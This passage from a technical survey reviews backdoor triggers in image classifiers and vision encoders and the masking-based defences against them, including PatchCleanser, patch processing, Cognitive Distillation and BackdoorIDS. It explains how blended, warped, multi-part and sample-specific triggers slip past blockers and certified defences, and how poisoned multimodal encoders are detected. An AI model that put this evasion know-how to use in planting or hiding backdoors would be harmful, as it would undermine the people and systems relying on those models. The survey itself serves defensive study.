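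To test this, they searched for patterns that push an image's activations in the trigger's direction without changing any pixel by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and backdoor, these patterns made the network predict the target class between 63% and 100% of the time.

They then used two methods to repair ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and repeated the search. BAN retrains the network while adding noise to its neurons, and NAD retrains it to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean network does.

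| Original backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Image-wide warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Sample-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

By the usual test, seven of the eight repairs succeeded, since they reduced the original trigger's success rate to roughly the 10% expected by chance. According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, a higher rate than in any of these results.

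A third repair best fits the situation of someone who has located a trigger. Abad and colleagues pasted the known trigger onto correctly labeled training images and retrained the network on them. The original trigger mostly stopped working, except when it was sample-specific, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Retraining on the alternative triggers did no better. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, the alternative triggers used for retraining still succeeded 97.7% of the time, and newly computed ones succeeded 97.2% of the time.

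### Is it still the same backdoor?

Adversarial examples complicate these results, because similar patterns can make a network with no backdoor predict a chosen class. Read literally, the definition of the backdoor region covers every image that the network assigns to the target class, including genuine members of that class, so it doesn't exclude these cases.

The best control would be to run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor and compare the success rates. Abad and colleagues report only that the original triggers have no effect on such networks. They also ran an ordinary targeted attack on backdoored networks, without using the trigger's direction. With a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack succeeded 99.89% of the time and their own method 99.78%.

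They reply that their patterns follow the trigger's direction more closely than the ordinary attack's patterns do. But that direction mainly raises the target class's logit, so any successful push towards the class is likely to follow it to some extent. In another test, they disturbed images without aiming for any particular class, and the target was among the classes the network chose least often, so the backdoor had not made it an especially easy mistake. The experiments show that repaired networks remain easy to push into the target class, but they don't show how much of this weakness comes from the backdoor.

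The patterns are also of limited use to an attacker, because computing one requires the network's weights and a separate search for each image. Abad and colleagues leave open whether a single alternative trigger could work on many images. Defenders have more reason to worry about Wenger and colleagues' finding that many everyday accessories activated the bandana backdoor.

Blocking a located trigger therefore protects only against that pattern and close matches. After retraining a network, the defender should also test it with other patterns, and run the same tests on a clean network if one is available, to see how much of the remaining weakness is unrelated to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend repairs that target the activations and not just the known trigger. They also note that a defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because any pattern that activates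 the backdoor is enough.

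## 2021 to 2026: Matching the blocker to the size of the trigger

Every defence that covers part of an image must set the size of the covered area. NEO takes the blocker's size as an input, while SentiNet and Februus set it indirectly through a heat threshold. A blocker that is too small leaves part of the trigger working. One that is too large also hides the object, so the prediction may stay wrong, or may change on an image that has no trigger. TRIM limits the area it covers.

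### How often a random blocker covers the trigger

Take a square image n pixels wide, a trigger p pixels wide and a blocker m pixels wide. The blocker has to stay inside the image, so it has n − m + 1 possible positions along each axis. If the trigger is not close to an edge, m − p + 1 of those positions hide its full width. The same holds for its height, so one random placement hides the whole trigger with probability

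P = ((m − p + 1) / (n − m + 1))²

and at least one of k placements does so with probability 1 − (1 − P)^k. For the 400 placements that NEO uses, this gives:

| Image width | Trigger width | Blocker width | Trigger's position | One placement | 400 placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 3 | anywhere | 0.11% | 36% |
| 32 | 3 | 5 | away from the edges | 1.15% | 99% |
| 32 | 3 | 5 | exact corner | 0.13% | 40% |
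| 224 | 30 | 30 | anywhere | 0.003% | 1% |
| 224 | 30 | 45 | away from the edges | 0.79% | 96% |

A blocker of exactly the trigger's size works in only one position. On a small image, making it two pixels wider raises that to nine positions, and the search almost always succeeds.

The extra width doesn't help if the trigger is in the exact corner, because only a blocker in the same corner can hide it. This matters because researchers often put their test triggers in a corner. Letting the blocker hang over the edge of the image would mostly solve the problem. Allowing every position that overlaps the image by at least one pixel raises the 40% in the table to 94%.

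These figures are for hiding the whole trigger, but hiding part of it may be enough to change the prediction. In the earlier worked example, the prediction changed once the blocker hid just over 44% of the trigger. With a 3 by 3 blocker and a 3 by 3 trigger, five positions hide at least six of the nine pixels, and 400 random placements have an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

A blocker that covers only part of the trigger can still fail the confirmation test. With the same made-up logits, the pasted part has to contain just over 56% of the trigger to change a clean image's prediction, so hiding half of the trigger would cause a transition that the test rejects. Hiding six of the trigger's nine pixels is enough to cause the transition and pass the test.

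### A grid that always covers it

Random placements leave gaps and repeat themselves. A defender can instead move the blocker across the image in steps of s pixels, with one last blocker flush against the far edge. Wherever the trigger begins, some blocker begins at the same pixel or at most s − 1 pixels before it. That blocker reaches the end of the trigger if

m ≥ p + s − 1

The number of positions along each axis is (n − m)/s, rounded up, plus one. For a 3-pixel trigger on a 32-pixel image, the defender can choose among these grids:

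| Step | Blocker width | Placements | Share of the image under each blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 225 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 8 | 25 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 12 | 9 | 14.1% |

The settings in every row always cover the trigger, even in a corner. With 64 random placements, the same 6-pixel blocker would cover a trigger away from the edges 76% of the time and a trigger in a corner 8% of the time. The settings in the lower rows take less computation but hide more of the object.

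The certainty depends on p. If the trigger is really 5 pixels wide, the grid of 64 blockers hides all of it in only about a third of its possible positions. If it is 7 pixels wide, no blocker in the grid can hide all of it.

### PatchCleanser's guarantee

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use such a grid to prove that a classifier gives the right answer despite an adversarial patch. The proof covers any patch up to an assumed size, whatever it shows and wherever it is on the image. They call the blockers masks, and their method uses them in two rounds:

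1. Put each mask on the image in turn and classify the result. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Leave it in place, add every mask in the grid as a second one, and classify again. If all these predictions agree, return their label.
3. If no mask passes the second round, return the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes a network classify a stop sign as "speed limit", and only one of 36 masks hides the sticker. In the first round, the network predicts "speed limit" with 35 of the masks and "stop" with the other one. With that one mask kept in place, the sticker stays hidden wherever the second mask goes, so the network should keep predicting "stop", and the method returns "stop".

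PatchCleanser's second round of masking can reject a misleading change in prediction. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a pomeranian, a mask over the dog's face changes the prediction to "tennis ball", but adding a second mask over the ball would probably change it again. The predictions would then disagree, and PatchCleanser would discard "tennis ball". PatchCleanser uses only more masks to check a changed prediction, whereas NEO uses clean images.

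The guarantee rests on a condition called two-mask correctness: the network must classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, and the grid can cover the patch, the method can't return a wrong label:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask removes the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement.
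- The right label always passes the second round if its mask removed the patch, because every second mask then leaves it unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues check the condition on labelled test images and call the share that passes the certified accuracy. No patch within the assumptions can push accuracy on the test set below this figure. Their default grid has 36 masks. For a vision transformer and ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives these results, with the mask widths calculated from their formula:

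| Assumed patch | Mask | Share of the image under each mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 90 × 90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 130 × 130 | 34% | 20.5% |

Accuracy on clean images falls slightly, from 84.8% for the undefended network to 83.9% with the smallest of these masks, and stays above 80% with the largest.

The certified figures also indicate roughly how often covering changes a prediction when there is no trigger. The undefended network labels about 85% of the photographs correctly, but only 62% keep their correct label under every pair of 64-pixel masks. So for roughly 23% of the photographs, some pair of masks turns a right answer into a wrong one. With 130-pixel masks, the figure is more than 60%. A defender who treated every such change as a sign of a trigger would raise many false alarms.

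### What the guarantee assumes about size

The defender has to choose an upper limit for the patch size. Guessing too high is fairly safe. The check uses only the masks, so a defender who assumes a 64-by-64-pixel patch gets the 46.1% guarantee even if the real patch is 32 by 32. This guarantee is 16 points lower than with the right guess, but clean accuracy barely changes. Guessing too low is worse, because the patch may not fit under any mask, and then the proof no longer applies.

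Shape matters too. A patch covering 1% of the image could be a 22-pixel square or a strip one pixel high and as wide as the image. To cover every rectangle of that area, Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six shapes. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the change lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

A finer grid allows smaller masks but takes longer. The method took 672 milliseconds per image with the 36 masks on one graphics card. Settings chosen for speed cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

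*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified defences for single-label classifiers. Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one, using a set of masks that covers each possible location several times. The number of classifier runs therefore grows linearly with the number of masks, not quadratically. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's.

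### Does it protect a backdoored network?

The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If a backdoored network classifies a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, adding a small enough trigger to that image can't change PatchCleanser's prediction. This holds even if the attacker trained the network to react to the masks, because the network would then fail this two-mask check.

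Xiang and colleagues measured the published percentages on networks they had trained honestly and, by default, on images with two large random squares cut out, so that the networks would cope with masks. A defender who receives a finished network from a supplier can't count on such training. They would have to repeat the check on that network with labelled, trigger-free images, and the certified accuracy might be much lower.

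The assumption about size is also harder to justify for a backdoor. An attacker who can only put a sticker on an object has to keep the change in one place, but an attacker who controls training can choose a blended trigger, which small masks can't cover. PatchCleanser could therefore certify a high share of images on a network with such a backdoor, but the certificates would not apply to the trigger.

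### A black square over the hottest point

A heat map can reduce the search to a single placement, but the defender still has to choose the blocker's size. The black-square defence in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* assumes the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, typically about 2% to 5% of the image. In the main tests, the trigger and the blocker are both 30 by 30 pixels.

For vision transformers, the map comes from the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next layer. GradRollout multiplies these weights by gradients for the predicted class and averages over the attention heads, which each compute their own weights in parallel. For convolutional networks, the paper uses Grad-CAM and similar methods.

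The attack is harder to spot than BadNets because the poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses it. Each backdoor makes the network classify images of one class as another, such as mountain bikes as iPods, and the table averages results for ten such pairs. Overlap is the same measure as in the 2020 tests of saliency maps, applied here to the black square and the trigger.

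| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 0.47 |
| PatchConv (transformer) | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 0.27 |
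| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% | 0.66 |

On the transformers, the square often covered the trigger, and the prediction often returned to the true class. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before the defence and 66% after it. CaiT's accuracy on triggered images rose from 5.8% to 56.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell by anywhere from 2 points for ViT-Base to 11 for CaiT, so the paper's description of the drop as minimal fits only some of the networks.

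Covering part of the trigger seems to have been enough in many cases. If every square on ViT-Base had overlapped the trigger equally, the average overlap of 0.47 would mean that each square hid about 64% of the trigger. The same average could also come from some squares covering the trigger and others missing it completely.

On ResNet-50, the square almost always missed the trigger. Attack success rose slightly, by about 12 images out of 500. This could be chance, but a rise is also expected from the logits when a blocker hides the object and leaves the trigger visible.

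The paper concludes that convolutional networks can't locate the trigger because of their architecture. It tested three kinds of heat map on ResNet-18, and none of them helped. That is good evidence for the conclusion under this attack, but the conclusion is too broad, because Februus used Grad-CAM to remove visible BadNets-style triggers from convolutional networks. The attack was also weaker on these networks, which may explain some of the misses, as with AlexNet. The same group returned to the differences between architectures in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024).

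The 2022 paper tested what happens when the defender gets the size wrong by varying the square from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels while keeping the trigger at 30 by 30. The attack succeeded least often when the sizes matched. Almost every other size still did better than no defence, and accuracy on clean images of the attacked class changed little.

A square larger than the trigger does worse than one that matches it, even though the larger square hides more of the trigger when the hottest point is slightly off. This is probably because the extra area hides more of the object, as in the last row of the earlier worked example.

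Covering the hottest region of images during training as well can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. When the group did this, ViT-Base's accuracy under the defence on clean images of the attacked class rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, and attack success fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. This requires control over training, so people who only use a finished model can't do it.

### Dropping a tenth of the image at random

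In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing a blocker for each trigger. (This is a different Doan from the lead author of Februus.) Their method divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, then repeatedly blanks out about 10% of the squares at random and counts how often the label changes. A vision transformer usually recognises an object with a few squares missing, so a high count suggests that the prediction depends on a small area.

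The size of the trigger still matters. If it fits inside one grid square, blanking six of the 64 squares hides it in about 9% of trials. If it straddles four squares, blanking six hides all four in about one trial in 42,000 and at least one of them in 33% of trials. The method therefore relies heavily on covering only part of the trigger when it crosses the grid lines.

For blended triggers, the method also shuffles the squares. Shuffling destroys the object's shape, but a pattern spread over the whole image tends to survive, so unusually few label changes suggest a trigger. The defender sets the limits by running both procedures on fewer than 1,000 clean images. The method flags an image if blanking changes its label more often than for 90% of the clean images, or if shuffling changes it less often than for 90% of them.

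On a vision transformer with a BadNets trigger, the method caught 90.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on 0.5% of clean ones. For German traffic signs, the rates were 94.9% and 1.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 95.8% of triggered images but also flagged 35% of clean ones. Doan and colleagues write that false alarms on vision transformers stay below 3%, which is not true of their Tiny ImageNet result. Against a blended trigger that looks like a reflection, the method caught 84% to 91% of triggered images and flagged 4% to 17% of clean ones.

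Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, tested patch processing again on newer attacks against vision transformers, including the image encoders of models that combine images and text:

| Attack | Trigger or method | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One optimised patch in the top-left corner | 90.6% | 18.4% |
| TrojViT | Several patches, placed differently in each image | 87.6% | 21.4% |
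| BadCLIP | One 32 × 32 patch in the centre | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| BadEncoder | Backdoor in a self-supervised encoder | 85.4% | 21.6% |
| DRUPE | The same, designed to look statistically normal | 76.0% | 23.7% |
| Low-Frequency | Trigger in the image's frequencies | 100% | 17.1% |
| Blended-Optimized | Optimised pattern over the whole image | 88.2% | 20.9% |
| Label-Consistent | Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 0% | 20.2% |

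Detection rates mostly stayed high, but the method wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean images. Its two thresholds may explain much of this, since each can flag up to 10% of clean images, or up to 20% together. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

The result for Label-Consistent is worse than guessing. The method flagged 20% of clean images and no triggered ones, so the triggered images must have fallen within the normal range for both counts. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the type of trigger but don't investigate further.

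They ran the retest to compare patch processing with their own detector, which doesn't cover any of the image and needs no guess about the trigger's size. It flags an image if the network's attention heads all concentrate on the same place, which tends to happen with patch triggers, or if they differ unusually in how widely they spread their attention, which is more typical of blended triggers. On BadCLIP, it caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. It took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 0.83 for patch processing. But it needs the network's attention weights, so customers of a prediction service can't use it.

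Patch processing needs only the predicted label, but some models don't produce one. Huang and colleagues could not apply it to BadVision, a backdoor in a model that writes captions, because the model outputs free text and the method has no label changes to count.

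## 2017 to 2026: Triggers that no single blocker can cover

A blocker of the right size works only if the trigger sits in one place. Some triggers cover the whole image, come in several copies or pieces, bend the image without adding anything to it, or change from one image to the next. NEO excludes triggers that spread widely, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that a defence tuned for compact patches can fail badly on blended and sample-specific triggers. How a blocker fails depends on the kind of trigger, and one kind is unusually easy to disable.

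### A pattern mixed into the whole image

The blended trigger comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They mixed a second picture into each image, pixel by pixel:

blended image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original image

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the pattern's strength. If α is 0.2, a pixel with brightness 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern becomes 120. They used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, and could mix in the noise more strongly before people noticed it.

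Covering part of such an image hides some of the trigger, but it also hides some of the object. In the earlier worked example, the object gives its true class a logit of 6, and the trigger raises the target's logit from 1 to 10. Suppose now that the trigger and the evidence for the true class are both spread evenly over the image. Covering a share a of the image then leaves these logits:

target class: 10 − 9a

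true class: 6 − 6a

The target's lead is 4 − 3a, which is positive for every a from 0 to 1:

| Share of the image covered | Target logit | True-class logit | Probability of the target, counting only these two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 98.2% |
| 25% | 7.75 | 4.5 | 96.3% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3 | 92.4% |
| 75% | 3.25 | 1.5 | 85.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |

The lead in each row is a weighted average of the leads in the first and last rows, so the prediction could change only if the network favoured the true class on a completely covered image. That would be a coincidence, because the network's output is the same for every completely covered image.

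Real images are less even, because the object is often in the middle while a blended trigger also reaches the background. A cover that hid half of the trigger and none of the object would leave the true class ahead by 6 to 5.5. But that cover would have to be a large frame around the object, and the defender would have to know where the object was. A square covering 10% of the image, about the most that NEO allows for, hides at most a tenth of an evenly spread trigger and lowers the target's logit only to 9.1.

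Blending is one of several ways to fill an image with a trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) tests a detector on eight attacks, including one that adds a sine wave and another that adds what looks like a natural reflection. *TCAP* (2026) also includes a trigger that changes the image's frequency components, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it.

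### Two triggers, or one trigger in pieces

An image can also contain two separate triggers, each strong enough on its own. If each adds 9 to the target's logit, the target leads 19 to 6. Covering one trigger leaves the target ahead 10 to 6, so the prediction stays the same. This failure depends on the number of triggers in the image, since a network can be trained to respond to several triggers without ever receiving an image that contains more than one.

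A single trigger made of several pieces can behave differently, depending on how the pieces work together:

| What the image contains | Target logit, nothing covered | Target logit, one piece covered | True-class logit | Prediction with one piece covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers that add 9 each | 19 | 10 | 6 | target |
| Three pieces that add 3 each | 10 | 7 | 6 | target |
| Three pieces that add 9, but only together | 10 | 1 | 6 | true class |

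In the second row, the defender has to cover two pieces at once to change the prediction. In the third row, covering any one piece is enough, so a search can succeed at any of three places instead of only one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who developed the TRIM defence, say that hiding a weaker trigger may change nothing while a dominant one remains visible, but that removing only some pieces of a distributed trigger can weaken it enough to change the prediction.

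In the third row, however, the confirmation test rejects a region that is part of the trigger. When NEO or SentiNet pastes one piece onto clean images, the backdoor doesn't activate because the other two pieces are missing. To pass the test, the defender would have to paste all three pieces together.

Two sufficient triggers also defeat PatchCleanser, whose proof covers a single patch. If the triggers are too far apart for one mask to hide both, the network predicts the target class with every mask in the first round. Because the predictions agree, the method returns the target class without starting the second round.

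A defender could cover two places at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 64 positions has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Probabilities help a little, but only if the service returns exact scores. In the example, covering one of two triggers lowers the target's probability from 99.9998% to 98.2%.

### Bending the image

Another attack, WaNet, warps the entire image instead of adding a pattern. According to *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), it shifts the positions of pixels according to a smooth grid, which makes the change hard to see. In its training setup, 70% of the images are clean, 10% have the attacker's warp and the target label, and 20% have a randomly altered warp and their true label. The altered warps should teach the network to respond to the attacker's warp and ignore similar distortions.

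A nearly invisible warp can be a strong trigger. On ImageNet, the attack in *CLIP-Inspector* worked 96% of the time on the data seen in training and 90% on the rest.

A warp trigger consists of small shifts in the object's own outlines and textures, so a blocker that hides the trigger also hides the object. Pasting part of the image elsewhere doesn't help much either, which is why the detector that swaps rectangles between images needed its noise test to catch warps.

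### A different pattern in every image

Sample-specific triggers differ from image to image, and some cause a separate problem because they are also spread over the whole image. One example is an attack called SSBA or ISSBA, which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues include in their study of trigger characteristics. It feeds each image and a short text chosen by the attacker into a second network, which hides the text in the image as very faint changes. Covering part of the image fails here, as it does with a blended trigger, because the rest of the trigger remains.

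Other sample-specific triggers change only a few scattered pixels. A cover may hide enough of them to change the prediction, but the confirmation test can still miss a trigger that doesn't work on other images. TRIM, which stores triggers it has already found, also did worst on input-aware triggers, a sample-specific type.

### The smallest part that is enough

Covering a region tests whether the network needs it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, propose the reverse. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough to keep the network's output the same. It learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "replace", by minimising

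|f(x) − f(x′)| + w1 × (sum of the mask values) + w2 × (roughness of the mask)

x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × random colour

x is the original image and x′ is the masked one. The output f can be the logits or the activations of the last convolutional layer. The first term penalises any change in the output, the second penalises every pixel that the mask keeps, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The weights w1 and w2 balance the three terms. The search takes 100 steps and uses the network's gradients, so it requires white-box access.

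The replacement colour changes at every step because a fixed colour can match part of the trigger, as a blocker can. When Huang and colleagues replaced pixels with black, the mask kept only the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the method wrongly treated the black pixels as unimportant.

The first tests of the method used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 attacks. For a clean image, the mask was large and followed the object. For triggers made of patches or scattered pixels, it was small and showed the important part of the trigger. The other eight attacks changed the whole image, but their masks were also small, made up of scattered pixels that had little to do with the object.

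Huang and colleagues then tested whether the rest of the trigger mattered. They kept each image-wide trigger only where the mask was above a low threshold, about 40% of the image, and restored the clean pixels everywhere else. Networks trained on these reduced triggers responded to the full triggers about as well as before, and slightly better for three attacks, including WaNet. So a network can learn the backdoor from less than half of the trigger. But the test images still contained the full trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that 40% of it is enough to activate an existing backdoor.

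Even if a small mask keeps enough of a blended trigger to activate the backdoor, covering those pixels may not disable it, because other parts of the trigger may also be enough. The prediction would then stay the same.

### How well mask size separates triggered images

Cognitive Distillation flags an image if the sum of its mask values is unusually small. When the network is already in use, the defender computes the masks of some confirmed clean images and sets the threshold at

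threshold = mean − γ × standard deviation

where γ controls how strict the test is. Huang and colleagues tested several network types and 12 attacks, and compared their method with STRIP. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on test images, averaged over the networks (guessing scores 0.5):

| Trigger | Cognitive Distillation | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.947 | 0.977 |
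| A few pixels, different in every image | 0.979 | 0.898 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 0.934 | 0.830 |
| Sine wave over the whole image | 0.909 | 0.574 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| Colour filter | 0.973 | 0.483 |
| Hidden text, different in every image (ISSBA) | 1.000 | 0.687 |

The ISSBA row is for ImageNet photographs and the others are for CIFAR-10. STRIP did slightly better than Cognitive Distillation on the simple patch, but much worse on most triggers that change the whole image. Cognitive Distillation's lowest score across the 12 attacks was 0.853, for a patch combined with optimised noise.

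The scores behind these averages differ widely between networks. For the patch, the score was 1.000 on ResNet-18 but 0.776 on a deeper network of a related type. For the blended trigger, it was 0.998 on ResNet-18 and 0.752 on GoogLeNet. The masks in the first experiment also came from ResNet-18, so they show the method close to its best.

A high score doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. Huang and colleagues set γ to 1 in one test. This threshold would flag about 16% of clean images if their mask sizes followed a normal distribution. A larger γ would cause fewer false alarms but more missed triggers.

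A dataset bias that nobody planted can also produce a small mask. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities and picked out the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks. For the gender classifier, the attributes most strongly linked to these images were blond hair and heavy makeup, a known bias of that dataset. Like a trigger, this bias lets the network classify an image from very little of it.

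Huang and colleagues also found that detection weakened for patches about as large as the main content of the image, which are easy to see, and for blended triggers at strengths below 2%, where the attack itself lost much of its effect. When they changed the training to make the network respond to the trigger more evenly, detection still scored above 0.8 for patch and blended triggers. The masks did grow for triggers that change an image's style, but those attacks then succeeded at most 40% of the time.

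### Masking until the trigger fails

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses masking without gradients or clean images. (This is not the Huang who led Cognitive Distillation.) Its detector checks the images given to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the image's content). Other networks use the embedding to classify the image or write a caption. Many users download encoders from third parties, so a backdoor in one encoder can affect many systems.

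The detector has four steps:

1. It divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and masks the squares one after another in random order. It keeps every intermediate image until three quarters of the squares are masked.
2. It runs the encoder on each of these images, which gives a sequence of embeddings.
3. It measures the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a number s to get a radius. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
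4. It groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying within the radius of one another in dense groups. One group means that the image is clean, and more than one means that it contains a trigger.

In a triggered image, the trigger dominates the embedding, so the first five embeddings, with only a few squares masked, are almost identical and the radius is tiny. Once the masks hide enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to one that reflects the object. This jump is larger than the radius, so the embeddings fall into two groups. In a clean image, every masked square changes the embedding a little, so the radius is larger and the embeddings stay in one group.

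This seems to conflict with the logit example, in which the target stayed ahead however much of the image was covered. The example assumed that the trigger's effect falls in proportion to the hidden area. Huang and colleagues instead found that a trigger keeps working until the masks have affected almost half of it, then fails. Suppose that the trigger adds its full 9 until half of it is hidden and nothing after that:

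| Share of the image masked | Target logit | True-class logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | target |
| 25% | 10 | 4.5 | target |
| 45% | 10 | 3.3 | target |
| 60% | 1 | 2.4 | true class |
| 75% | 1 | 1.5 | true class |
| 90% | 1 | 0.6 | target |

The target's lead grows at first, because the masks hide the object while the trigger keeps its full effect, and then suddenly disappears. In the last row, so little of the object is left that the prediction again barely depends on it. This may also explain why the detector stops once three quarters of the image is masked. When Huang and colleagues continued until the whole image was masked, the embeddings of clean images also shifted sharply, and false alarms rose. Stopping anywhere between 50% and 90% made little difference.

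### What BackdoorIDS detected

The tests used four attacks. BadEncoder and DRUPE have a white 10 by 10 square in the corner of a 32 by 32 image, and BadCLIP has an optimised 32 by 32 patch in the centre of a photograph. BadVision has an optimised pattern blended over the whole image, in a model that writes captions. Patch processing, the earlier method that drops and shuffles squares, serves as a comparison:

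| Attack and encoder | Triggered images caught, BackdoorIDS | Clean images flagged, BackdoorIDS | Triggered images caught, patch processing | Clean images flagged, patch processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 84.3% | 22.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 74.7% | 25.1% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 31.8% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 83.0% | 26.8% |
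| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 41.0% | 27.5% |

BackdoorIDS caught the blended trigger at least as often as the patches, although no single blocker could have covered it. This is good evidence that heavy masking can disable triggers other than patches. But it comes from one blended attack and only 100 triggered images, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 92% to 99%. The tests did not include warps or triggers that differ in every image.

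BackdoorIDS protects against DRUPE better than the number of images it missed suggests, because the trigger worked on only 49% of those images, compared with 90% of the images it caught. After the detector removed the images it flagged, 7.6% of all triggered images still produced the target class.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If 10 images in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would flag nine or ten of them and about 2,570 clean images, based on its detection and false-alarm rates for BadCLIP with the vision transformer. Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean image as an error, which lowers this encoder's accuracy from 61.4% to 46.9%. They consider the loss acceptable for the added security, but most services would probably disagree if triggers were rare.

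Using a coarser grid, with 8 by 8 squares instead of 16 by 16, reduced false alarms for the same attack from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. In the example above, the detector would catch eight or nine of the ten triggered images and flag only about 670 clean ones. Larger masks are more likely to overlap the trigger early, which can make the first five embeddings less alike and the radius too large.

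The random order of the masks mattered little. Over ten orders, the detection rate for BadEncoder stayed between 94.7% and 96.2%. Checking an image took 0.03 seconds with the small encoders, 0.2 seconds with CLIP and 3.2 seconds with the captioning model. But the defender has to see the embeddings, so someone who receives only a label or a caption from a prediction service can't use the method.

### Detecting a trigger without locating it

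The jump in the embeddings shows that the image contains something dominant, but not where it is. By the time a large trigger stops working, the detector may have masked half of the image in scattered squares. The last square masked before the jump may have hidden part of a patch, but many other squares contributed, and a different random order would end on a different square. A blended trigger has no small region to find.

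NEO detects a trigger only by finding its position, but a detector that follows the effect of masking the whole image can succeed without finding it. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate computer screens, caught about 90% of the cases with a blended overlay, although the regions it returned had an average overlap of only 0.016 with the trigger.

A defender who can't locate the trigger has no region to paste onto clean images or to inpaint. The defender can only reject the image or regenerate all of it, and regeneration is less reliable. Huang and colleagues tested two defences that alter the whole image and restore it with a diffusion model. Against BadEncoder's white square, ZIP left an attack success rate of 16% and SampDetox left 11%. Against BadVision's blended pattern, the rates were 82% with ZIP and 44% with SampDetox. Rejecting every image that BackdoorIDS flagged reduced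 the blended attack's success rate to 3%, but BackdoorIDS also flagged almost a quarter of the clean images.

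## 2026: Covering image segments instead of squares

A square blocker rarely fits the trigger exactly. TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy presented in September 2026, instead uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions along visible outlines. It then removes these regions one at a time to see which of them the prediction depends on. Like NEO, TRIM needs only the predicted class from the model, but it doesn't need the clean images or the guess about the trigger's size that NEO requires.

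### From segments to a repaired image

TRIM handles each image in these steps:

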